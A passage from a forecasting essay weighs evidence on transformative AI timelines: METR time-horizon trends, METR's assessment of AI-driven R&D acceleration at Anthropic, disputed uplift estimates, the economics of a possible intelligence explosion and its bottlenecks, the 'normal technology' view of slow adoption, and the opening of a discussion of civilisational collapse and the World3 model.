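| A work month | 2.6 | 9 months (around September 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
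| A work year | 6.2 | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |

The arrival dates depend more on the doubling time than on the starting point. If today's true horizon were about 12 hours instead of 27, both targets would arrive about four months later at the recent rate. If the doubling time returned to seven months, the work-year target would arrive 21 months later.

The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant, which may not hold. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an essay from early 2026, attributes the fast trend partly to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. Companies could increase spending on this training very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but once it makes up a large part, that spending can grow only about as fast as the budget. The essay predicted a slower trend in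 2026 or 2027. A tenfold increase per year means doubling every 3.6 months, so by METR's November figures the slowdown had not begun.

Someone who reads a date for transformative AI off the table also assumes that a 50% success rate is useful enough, and that AI that can do a year of checkable software work can do most other work. A company can tolerate many failures if it can spot them quickly, but not if checking a year's work takes months.

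### Test tasks and ordinary work

Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on several measures of AI ability and found it on three, mostly in programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

METR's newer tasks give some direct evidence on such work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is close to what AI researchers do, so this failure is more relevant to judging progress toward a superhuman AI researcher than another hour of coding ability would be. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving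 on tasks that are hard to score.

Naam argues that the gap between tests and real work is enormous. Other forecasters had used a general index of AI ability to estimate time horizons at 80% success, which gave 26.7 hours for the leading models on 1 September 2026. Naam found that this was 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data on research work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon in Google's (about 9 minutes). The gaps were 33-fold and 41-fold when Naam compared estimates and internal data for the same models. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted.

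If the starting point is 12 minutes, a 2,000-hour work year is more than 13 doublings away. That would take four years at the recent rate and nearly eight at the older one.

Some of this gap comes from the estimate Naam criticizes. METR's own measurement is up to 27 hours at 50% success. On the curve above, that would be about 7 hours at 80% success, not 26.7 hours, which is still about 34 times as long as 12 minutes.

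Naam also answers several criticisms, including that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies and that some real tasks are impossible. The second could matter a great deal, because if a quarter of the tasks that staff give to AI were impossible, no AI could reach 80% success overall. To judge how much of the gap this explains, outsiders would need to know how often skilled people fail at the same tasks.

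### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses the separate question of whether AI is speeding up AI development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews. They also examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

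METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to tests than its rivals' are.

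Outsiders also can't see all the models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be explained by one sudden jump with no lasting change in the pace of progress. Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers see early signs that this could change soon.

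Readers have to take the 80% figure largely on trust. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods are improving and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said publishing this evidence could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, but the redactions also make the central claim harder to criticize. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. So the redacted evidence probably doesn't include a simple proof of the claim.

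The finding matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at the point where progress has roughly doubled, plausibly because of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged that the company had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that models from July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic had said that it might imminently meet its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

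Few forecasters had expected such a large effect so soon. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In METR's survey *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median 20% chance that progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. That survey used a different measure of progress, so METR's finding doesn't prove either group wrong.

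### How the AI Futures Project reached 2027

Lifland and colleagues combined METR's two estimates into one number. If progress is twice as fast and AI supplies 80% of the acceleration, they estimate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). They then used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
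| Extend the speed-up that staff report from using AI | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, who wrote the report on starting probabilities | Some time in 2027 |
| Filter the group's own model to match METR's finding | February 2027 |

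Most of the simple extrapolations leave out any further speed-up from automation, and including it would bring the date forward. But the group concedes that staff reports may be too optimistic. The methods also rely on much of the same evidence, most of it from one company over about a year, so their agreement counts for far less than agreement between six independent forecasts would.

The filtered model starts with the AI Futures Model, which simulates many possible futures with different assumptions about how quickly AI improves and how much that helps research. The group kept only the futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In half of those, a superhuman AI researcher arrives by February 2027. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because this meant AI's contribution was growing more slowly than in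 most of the futures kept under the first condition.

The group had published its previous forecasts less than three months before METR's report. Very few of the simulated futures in them had a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November, and even the most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, put the chance at less than 4%.

A forecast that fails this badly raises the question of what to distrust. Someone who believed the old model would begin with a 4% chance that AI was speeding up progress that much. Suppose METR had a 60% chance of reporting such a speed-up if it was real and a 10% chance of reporting it by mistake. The probability that it is real would then rise only to 20%:

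(0.04 × 0.6) ÷ (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 0.2

Most readers will think METR's eleven weeks of close access deserve more weight than this, but they can reach a higher figure only by trusting METR more or the old model less. Trusting the old model less also means trusting the February 2027 forecast less, because the forecast comes from that model. If the model is wrong because it left something out, filtering its futures selects those that match METR's number for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake, reached no firm conclusion and called their analysis highly preliminary. The simple extrapolations don't depend on the filtering, and they support dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

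### How much faster researchers would have to work

To double the overall rate of progress, AI must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra estimates the required speedup in three steps.

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. If training compute grows at its usual rate, methods have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses 2 to 3, to allow for doubt about METR's figures.
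2. Better methods require both researchers and experiments. If the two are equally important, making researchers *u* times as fast improves methods only √*u* times as fast. The uplift therefore has to be between 4 and 9.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After months of rapid progress, keeping up the pace requires a still larger uplift, perhaps about 10.

An uplift of 10 would be as if each researcher did ten days of work every day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would have to coordinate and some steps have to wait for others.

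Direct estimates of uplift vary enormously:

| Evidence | Uplift | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Informal polls of Anthropic staff, October 2026 | 12 | Staff answered with emoji reactions |
| Cotra's calculation from METR's assessment | About 10 | Assumes that computing power for experiments grew as usual |
| METR's calculation from code output, July 2026 | About 2.8 | Assumes that AI-written code is as good as earlier code |
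| Tadepalli's calculation from a survey of OpenAI researchers | About 1.3 | Compares the latest AI with an older model, not with no AI |

METR (2026) calculated AI's uplift from an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic. Because coding is only part of research, METR assumed it had taken up half of researchers' time before AI. One standard economic formula then gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, and every formula METR tried gave more than 2. These figures leave out any help AI gives with other work, such as choosing experiments.

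Surveys that ask people how much AI helps them have a poor record. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet afterwards thought AI had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge their own speed. METR (2026) found in May that a survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research likewise asks exactly what questions Anthropic put to its staff in an earlier survey, and how long they spent answering.

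Tadepalli at first relied on the 12-fold figure but later found even a sevenfold uplift implausible. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would be better off losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than losing its best AI. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree.

OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025. Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt in which research output is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. To make up for losing 30% of the computing power, AI must speed up labour by a factor of (1/0.7)^(0.45/0.55), or about 1.3. The answer about staff gives nearly the same factor. In this model, speeding up labour by a factor of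 1.3 makes overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

This question is better than the polls because people had to name a price. But the survey is weaker evidence against METR's finding than the gap between 12 and 1.3 suggests, because it covers a different company and leaves out what GPT-5.2 had already contributed. That omission may be small, since METR's period of faster progress began only shortly before GPT-5.2 came out. Tadepalli also expects the true uplift to be somewhat above 1.3.

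A speedup between the extremes seems most likely. *My picture of the present in AI*, another 2026 estimate, puts the speedup in engineering work at a factor of 1.6, which speeds up overall progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2. An engineering speedup nearer 3 would fit the rise in code output, but on Cotra's assumptions it would not be enough on its own to double the pace of overall progress.

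### Computing power for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but, as Tadepalli points out, not in the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. When AI makes researchers faster, a sensible company gives them more computing power, because otherwise they would have to wait to run their experiments. If Anthropic did this, AI was not the only cause of the acceleration.

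Using Greenblatt's model, Tadepalli calculates that doubling experimental computing power relative to its trend would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. In Cotra's second step, methods that improve 2.5 times as fast require an uplift of 2.5², or 6.25. The same doubling would halve the required uplift to about 3.1, which is close to the figure from code output but doesn't yet allow for the easy ideas running out.

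*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), a follow-up from 28 November, put AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. The exponents in Greenblatt's model show how this could happen. If experimental computing power grew in proportion to the uplift, labour would account for 55% of the combined effect of labour and computing power, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. AI would then be making progress about 2^0.44, or 1.36, times as fast. That is more than Greenblatt expected for 2026 but well below the 1.7 that the AI Futures Project used to filter its model.

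Tadepalli has a good argument that Anthropic *should* have expanded its experiments, but no published figures showing how much it did. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, though that total may include computing for customers as well as research. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023, so fourfold annual growth may be a continuation of the earlier trend.

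The cause of the acceleration matters for a forecast, even if AI deserves the credit because Anthropic bought more computing power in response to AI making its researchers faster. Software can spread through a company in days, while more computing power requires chips, electricity and money. If rapid progress depends on expanding all of these, it is less likely to keep accelerating through 2027.

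Tadepalli also has some doubt about how much uplift matters, because Google largely caught up with Anthropic's and OpenAI's public models in late 2026. Many people had assumed that those two companies would pull ahead because they had better internal models to help with research. This is only modest evidence, since Anthropic and OpenAI may still have a large lead in unreleased models.

Cotra wrote on 6 November and the AI Futures Project on 10 November, before Tadepalli published these objections, so neither responds to them. Anthropic could resolve much of the dispute by publishing how fast its experimental computing power has grown since October 2025 and by asking its researchers how much of their computing power they would give up to keep their current AI. If growth was normal and they would give up more than nine-tenths, an uplift of 10 would be hard to dispute. If growth was twice the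 normal rate and they would give up about a third, February 2027 would look far too early. Neither result would settle whether an AI that excels at AI research could soon do everything else.

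## Whether automated AI research would quickly transform the world

An AI that could replace the best AI researchers would not transform the world just by existing. Williams separates three claims that believers in short timelines usually hold together:

- Automation: within a few years, AI will do most of the work of building better AI, and progress will speed up dramatically.
- Superintelligence: the faster progress will soon produce systems far more capable than any person at virtually every cognitive task.
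- Transformation: superintelligence will change the world very shortly after it arrives, although electricity and the internet took decades to do so.

A person can accept any of these claims and still doubt the next.

### How doubt compounds

Suppose someone gives automated AI research an 80% chance of happening soon. If it happens, they give superintelligence a 60% chance of following quickly, and if that happens too, they give a rapid transformation of the world a 50% chance. The chance of all three happening is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24, so by their estimates the whole sequence is unlikely, even though they give each step at least a 50% chance if the earlier ones happen.

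The calculation works only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. In this example, the overall chance is 48% for superintelligence and 24% for transformation. Multiplying the overall figures (0.8 × 0.48 × 0.24) would give about 9%, which is far too low because it counts the doubt about automation three times.

The product also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. AI no better than a competent office worker might transform the economy if it were cheap enough. If the person gives such routes a 10% chance in the 52% of cases without early superintelligence, the total rises by about 5 percentage points, to 29%.

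Evidence about one step may not change the chances of the others. If METR's report on Anthropic raised someone's chance of automation from 50% to 80%, the chance of the whole sequence would rise only from 15% to 24%. Tadepalli argues that many readers of the report missed this. People with long timelines usually expect something outside AI research, such as a lack of data from other fields, to delay the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that matches top experts at everything. METR didn't study that step, so its report gives them no reason to change their minds about it. Mowshowitz, by contrast, expects that step to be quick, because a superhuman AI researcher could build the more general AI.

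### The feedback argument

The claim about automation has the best evidence of the three. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's figures that AI completed 1% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. They expect companies to automate AI research before most other work because it is mostly digital, it has many clear measures of success, and automating it would give a company a large advantage. They also note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

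The paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Tom Davidson, as well as the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity, though some work for companies trying to automate AI research.

Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI enlarges the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds still better AI. They estimate that if AI reached expert level at about today's running costs, one leading company's computers could do the work of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

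In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identified the main unknown in this argument as the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much intelligence a system gains by using its existing intelligence to improve itself. The returns could be poor, because researchers find the easy ideas first and each further improvement takes more work.

Economists express the balance as a number, *r*. If the total research done so far doubles, *r* is the number of times that AI software doubles in efficiency. Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient supplies twice as many automated researchers on the same computers. The loop therefore speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If researchers never duplicate each other's work and nothing else gets in the way, the time each doubling of efficiency takes follows this rule:

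next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

Here is what happens if the first doubling takes six months:

| *r* | Change in doubling time at each step | Length of the fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 12 months |
| 1.0 | None | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3.8 months |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 1.6 months |

Chan and colleagues take their range for *r*, 1.2 to 1.9, from a study of three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range after full automation and no other obstacle appeared, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. They stress that the data are limited and the models simplified.

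### Estimates of the loop's strength

This version of the condition treats all research labour as interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that implausible. It implies that enough first-year computer-science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on those tasks.

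An explosion requires both AI's efficiency and its capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress. In Tadepalli's model, when AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises research output to only about six times what the human researchers could produce alone. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times, because the human researchers can all concentrate on the remaining tenth. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same computing power over more tasks and gains no extra researchers.

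Tadepalli calculates one version of *r* for capability and another for efficiency, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion to occur. The estimate for capability is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Both exceeded 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The result depends mainly on how fast efficiency is improving, and estimates of that differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurred in 85% of the simulations with the fastest fifth of efficiency progress and in none of those with the slowest fifth.

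Naam (2026) is much more sceptical in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimating that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger than current data suggest just to sustain itself. Naam still expects AI to progress much faster than almost any other technology, and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's reasons: OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, each gain in ability should speed up research by less than the last, and going faster will take exponentially more money and computing power. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating, but within six weeks METR reported that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Naam acknowledged the finding in November but criticised Anthropic for the redactions.

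The argument about cost has held up better. Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found AI progress accelerating while each unit of progress became more expensive. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but can't rule one out, because the models in which explosions occur already assume that ideas get harder to find. An explosion depends on whether the automated workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

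When AI is used to improve AI, the speed of progress is limited by how long each round of improvement takes. Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that progress can become infinitely fast, as some models predict, only if that time rapidly approaches zero. Chan and colleagues report that a large training run can take three months or more. If every new generation of AI needed one, there could be at most four generations a year, however good the researchers were. Companies can avoid some of the delay by improving a model they have already trained, but nobody knows how much progress they can make this way. Ord also identifies kinds of growth that are faster than exponential but never become infinite, so an intelligence explosion could still be very fast without becoming infinitely fast.

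### What could hold the loop back

#### Experiments and computing power

Automated researchers would still have to test their ideas on computers. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily extra research labour can replace computing power. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay.

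Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power. If it is above 1, more labour can make up for a shortage of computing power; if it is below 1, the shortage soon limits research, however many researchers there are. Their estimate was 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, but −0.10 when they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

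With the same data, an explosion is therefore plausible under one assumption and implausible under the other, and Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which is right. They had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio taken from one press report about OpenAI in 2024.

The model by Ryan Greenblatt that Tadepalli used to estimate uplift is an intermediate case, in which research output is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If computing power stays fixed, doubling the labour raises output by only 46%, and *r* has to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, for the loop to speed up. If the historical estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 cover labour and computing power together, only the top of that range is high enough.

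The main reply is that good researchers waste fewer experiments because they choose better ideas, design tests more carefully and learn from small models what will work in large ones. A researcher who can learn as much from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a one-off gain like this doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, AI would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small experiments.

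#### Data from other fields

AI models get much of their ability from training on internet text, and Chan and colleagues expect the supply of it to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, companies work around this by having models attempt problems and training them on the results. The same method should work for AI research, since an AI can change some code, run it and see whether the result improved. In biology, testing an idea may take a slow and expensive experiment with living cells. An AI could therefore become the world's best AI researcher and still lack the data it would need to excel at biology to the same degree.

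People who expect a fast loop answer that a superhuman AI researcher could work on this problem too. Mowshowitz quotes a commenter who suggests that intelligence is partly the ability to fill one's own gaps. People also learn new jobs from far less data than current AI needs, so better learning methods must be possible. But this doesn't show how long AI would take to find them, and better learning methods would not make cells grow faster.

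#### Tasks without checkable answers

According to Smith, Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research is similar to mathematics. Both reward persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and both let AI practise on problems with answers it can check. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel expects AI to improve at AI research in the same way, after which progress would become radically faster.

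The comparison fits only part of a researcher's job. Researchers also have to decide which problems matter and whether a test measures what it is supposed to. When models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. Tadepalli finds it generally plausible that such tasks could delay superintelligence but takes no firm position. *Lossy self-improvement*, a 2026 essay, predicts that AI will become central to its own development without a runaway loop, because adding computing power and agents also adds loss and repetition.

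The best reply is that a bottleneck matters less if it keeps shrinking. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and three co-authors in which automating software and hardware research can produce an explosion if automation spreads quickly enough, even though some tasks remain hard to automate. But nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hard to automate or how much they would slow the rest, so I would distrust a probability near 0% or 100% for the superintelligence step.

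### From superintelligence to a changed world

The case for a rapid transformation applies the same reasoning to all technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. It describes a "technology explosion", in which automated researchers greatly speed up invention, and an "industrial explosion", in which machines do the physical work of building more machines. Output could then grow without waiting for more people to be born and trained.

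The best-known opposing case is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They accept that AI may be as important as electricity but expect its effects to take decades, because after a method is invented, companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned whole factories around electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because users need reliability and regulators demand evidence of it.

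Believers in a rapid transformation can reply that, unlike electricity, a superintelligence could plan the redesign of a factory, write the software and train the staff. New companies could also build themselves around AI from the start and take customers from slower rivals. This reply is strong for work done entirely on computers, but weaker where the delay comes from a law, a clinical trial or a power station that takes years to build. Chan and colleagues agree that even generally superhuman AI might not greatly speed up technological progress, because experiments, specialised supply chains and regulation take time.

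These delays in adoption would also hold back many of AI's benefits more than some of its dangers. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI might speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient.

In a 2025 interview with Patel, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, another co-founder of Epoch AI, said they thought AGI was still about 30 years away. They doubted that AI could set off an intelligence explosion by improving its own software, because software progress has depended on more computing power for experiments. They also expected AI to need several further abilities before it could do most jobs, and thought that most of its economic value would come from automating ordinary work across the economy. But they thought that once AI could replace most human labour, the economy might grow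 many times faster than it does today.

Erdil and Besiroglu think that sufficiently capable AI is far away but could change the economy quickly once it exists, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think that society would take decades to absorb even very capable AI. A sudden breakthrough in 2027 would therefore be strong evidence against Erdil and Besiroglu's view but much weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's.

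### What has happened so far

By November 2026, AI had solved several of the most famous problems in mathematics. Williams mentions a Millennium Prize problem and the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the field's best-known open problem, which a mathematician at Anthropic proved with the company's model Claude. These proofs are strong evidence that AI can surpass people where it can check its answers, but weaker evidence about how well it can do other work.

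The economist Daron Acemoglu argued that where AI has no good information about the desired outcome, it will mostly learn by copying people and so won't outperform them (quoted in Fisher and Severini, *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025). Success at mathematical proofs doesn't test this prediction, because a proof is either valid or not, but superhuman performance in management or design would be evidence against it.

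Williams says AI companies have built perhaps the fastest-growing industry in history, on a technology that works across countless domains. Their rising revenue shows that customers are adopting AI faster than a simple comparison with electricity would suggest. But a business can buy AI long before it reorganises around it, and economists have found much smaller effects on the wider economy.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published in November 2026, Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised US output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effects of the stock market boom. That increase came from investment in AI, and Furman called the signs of productivity gains from using AI "debatable and not large". US unemployment was 4.0% that month, according to HRD America, so AI had not caused mass unemployment, though hiring had stalled.

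Each camp can point to something it expected:

| View | What it led people to expect by now | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fast feedback loop | AI speeds up AI research before it changes most of the economy | METR found faster progress at Anthropic, probably due mostly to AI |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | Abilities improve well before measured productivity does | Famous proofs, with small effects on productivity |
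| Erdil and Besiroglu | Growing economic value, with no runaway loop yet | Fast-growing revenue, and no runaway loop so far |

The small effect on productivity is therefore weaker evidence against short timelines than it may seem. In *AI 2027*, too, AI transforms research inside one company before it transforms the rest of the economy. Suppose small effects in 2026 were 90% likely if AI spreads slowly and 70% likely if a rapid transformation is coming. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.3 in favour of slow spread, which would lower someone's estimate of the chance of a rapid transformation from 50% to 44%.

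Later evidence could distinguish between the views much better. If a superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027 and productivity had barely changed by 2032, that would strongly support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If productivity growth had instead risen from 2% a year to 10%, the comparison of AI with electricity would be very hard to defend.

### Assumptions that no measurement settles

Fisher and Severini argue that people disagree about transformative AI mainly because they hold different views of history and technology. They divide the debate into "transformationalists" and "skeptics". Some transformationalists think the transformation is inevitable, while others call it only likely. Some skeptics make long-term forecasts of their own but expect slower growth or use different models, while others doubt that anyone can usefully forecast so far ahead. Three questions separate the camps:

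1. Can intelligence exist outside biology, and would we recognise it? The philosopher John Searle argued against the possibility of building it.
2. How far ahead can anyone usefully forecast? Acemoglu limited his forecast of AI's effects to ten years, while Kurzweil extended a trend from the Big Bang to the 2040s.
3. Will technological progress accelerate, stay steady or stagnate? The answer depends on whether new ideas arrive faster than new obstacles.

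Both sides of the last question have made bad forecasts. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, expects growth to level off in an S-shaped curve. In 2005 he predicted that internet use would stabilise at around 72%, but in the United States it has since reached about 92%. Both men fitted a curve to past data and assumed it would continue. Fisher and Severini also cite a finding that research productivity has been halving about every 13 years, which supports the sceptics unless the number of automated researchers doubles in less time than that.

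Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025 that the answers to these questions "are not liable to scientific proof", which is now too strong for the third question. The feedback condition is a measurable version of that question, since *r* measures the growth of research ability against the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Companies could narrow the range of estimates by publishing how they divide their spending between people, experiments and automated researchers. The second question is harder to settle with data, and disagreement over it may explain why two economists can agree about *r* but not about whether to forecast 2040 at all.

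They also warn that believing AGI is inevitable can help bring it about. Vinge argued in 1993 that people would compete to build superintelligent machines because of the advantage of being first. If enough powerful companies and governments believe this, they will spend whatever they need to compete, and AI will arrive sooner than it otherwise would have.

### Speed, scale and direction

Williams thinks the sceptics' best arguments dispute only the speed and scale of the coming change. Scarce computing power might slow the research loop, a lack of data might make superintelligence uneven, and slow-moving institutions might delay the effects. None of these arguments implies that AI will stop improving or that it won't eventually transform society. Searle's argument does dispute where AI is heading, but Williams's "responsible" sceptics reject the idea that human abilities depend on something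 machines could never replicate.

A sceptic who accepts this distinction should give two probabilities, such as a 5% chance of a transformation within five years and a 60% chance within thirty. The 5% is a good reason not to quit a job or empty a pension fund, but the 60% would still matter to anyone choosing a career or writing a law meant to last for decades. Smith, introducing Naam's essay, takes no side on whether an intelligence explosion will happen, and expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" either way.

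## Judging predictions that civilisation will collapse first

Nearly every forecast of when transformative AI will arrive assumes that chip factories, power stations and international trade will keep working. People who expect civilisation to collapse first doubt this, and some of them see arguing over whether AI will arrive in 2027 or 2045 as a distraction. Even if they are right about the danger, they could be wrong about its effect on AI timelines, which depends on what collapses, how soon, and how likely the collapse is compared with the arrival of transformative AI.

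### What would have to collapse

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter gave the best-known academic definition of collapse, "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity" (quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Collapse*). He counts a level as established only if the society has been at it, or developing towards it, for more than one or two generations (extract in Synthetic Zero's *Joseph Tainter on 'Collapse'*, 2021). Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, lists what such a society can lose, including social ranks, specialised jobs and central control.

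Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, uses a stricter test. He told the podcast The Great Simplification (2025) that a societal collapse happens only when several structures fail together, so a failed government, a ruined economy or a population crash alone doesn't count. Asked whether the world is already collapsing, he said he didn't think so yet, though it was probably heading towards a decline.

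*The Limits to Growth* (1972) used "collapse" in yet another sense. According to the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), the word meant sharp falls in food, living standards and eventually population, which would leave later generations much worse off than earlier ones.

These definitions cover events with very different consequences for AI:

- Gradual decline can last for centuries. *How Civilizations Fall*, an essay on the pace of past collapses, gives the western Roman Empire about 310 years and the lowland Maya about 150. A decline that slow would leave chip makers in business beyond most of the dates in AI forecasts.
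- Regional breakdown, as in Somalia after its government fell in 1991, stops AI only if it strikes one of the few places that make advanced chips or train the leading models. Even then, other regions might rebuild the industry.
- A global loss of industrial capacity would halt AI for decades or for good. It has never happened, so history offers no direct record of how often to expect it.

Only the last of these would make AI timelines irrelevant. Much of the evidence for collapse concerns the other two.

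### How the 1972 model works

The Club of Rome, an international group worried about humanity's long-term problems, commissioned *The Limits to Growth* from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers built a computer model called World3, which simulates the world from 1900 to 2100 without dividing it into countries. Its five linked parts are population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, *Recalibration of limits to growth*, 2023).

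Two feedback loops make the simulated world grow exponentially. More people have more children, who become parents 15 to 30 years later, and more factories produce more goods to invest in further factories. In the scenario known as "business as usual", growth then turns into collapse:
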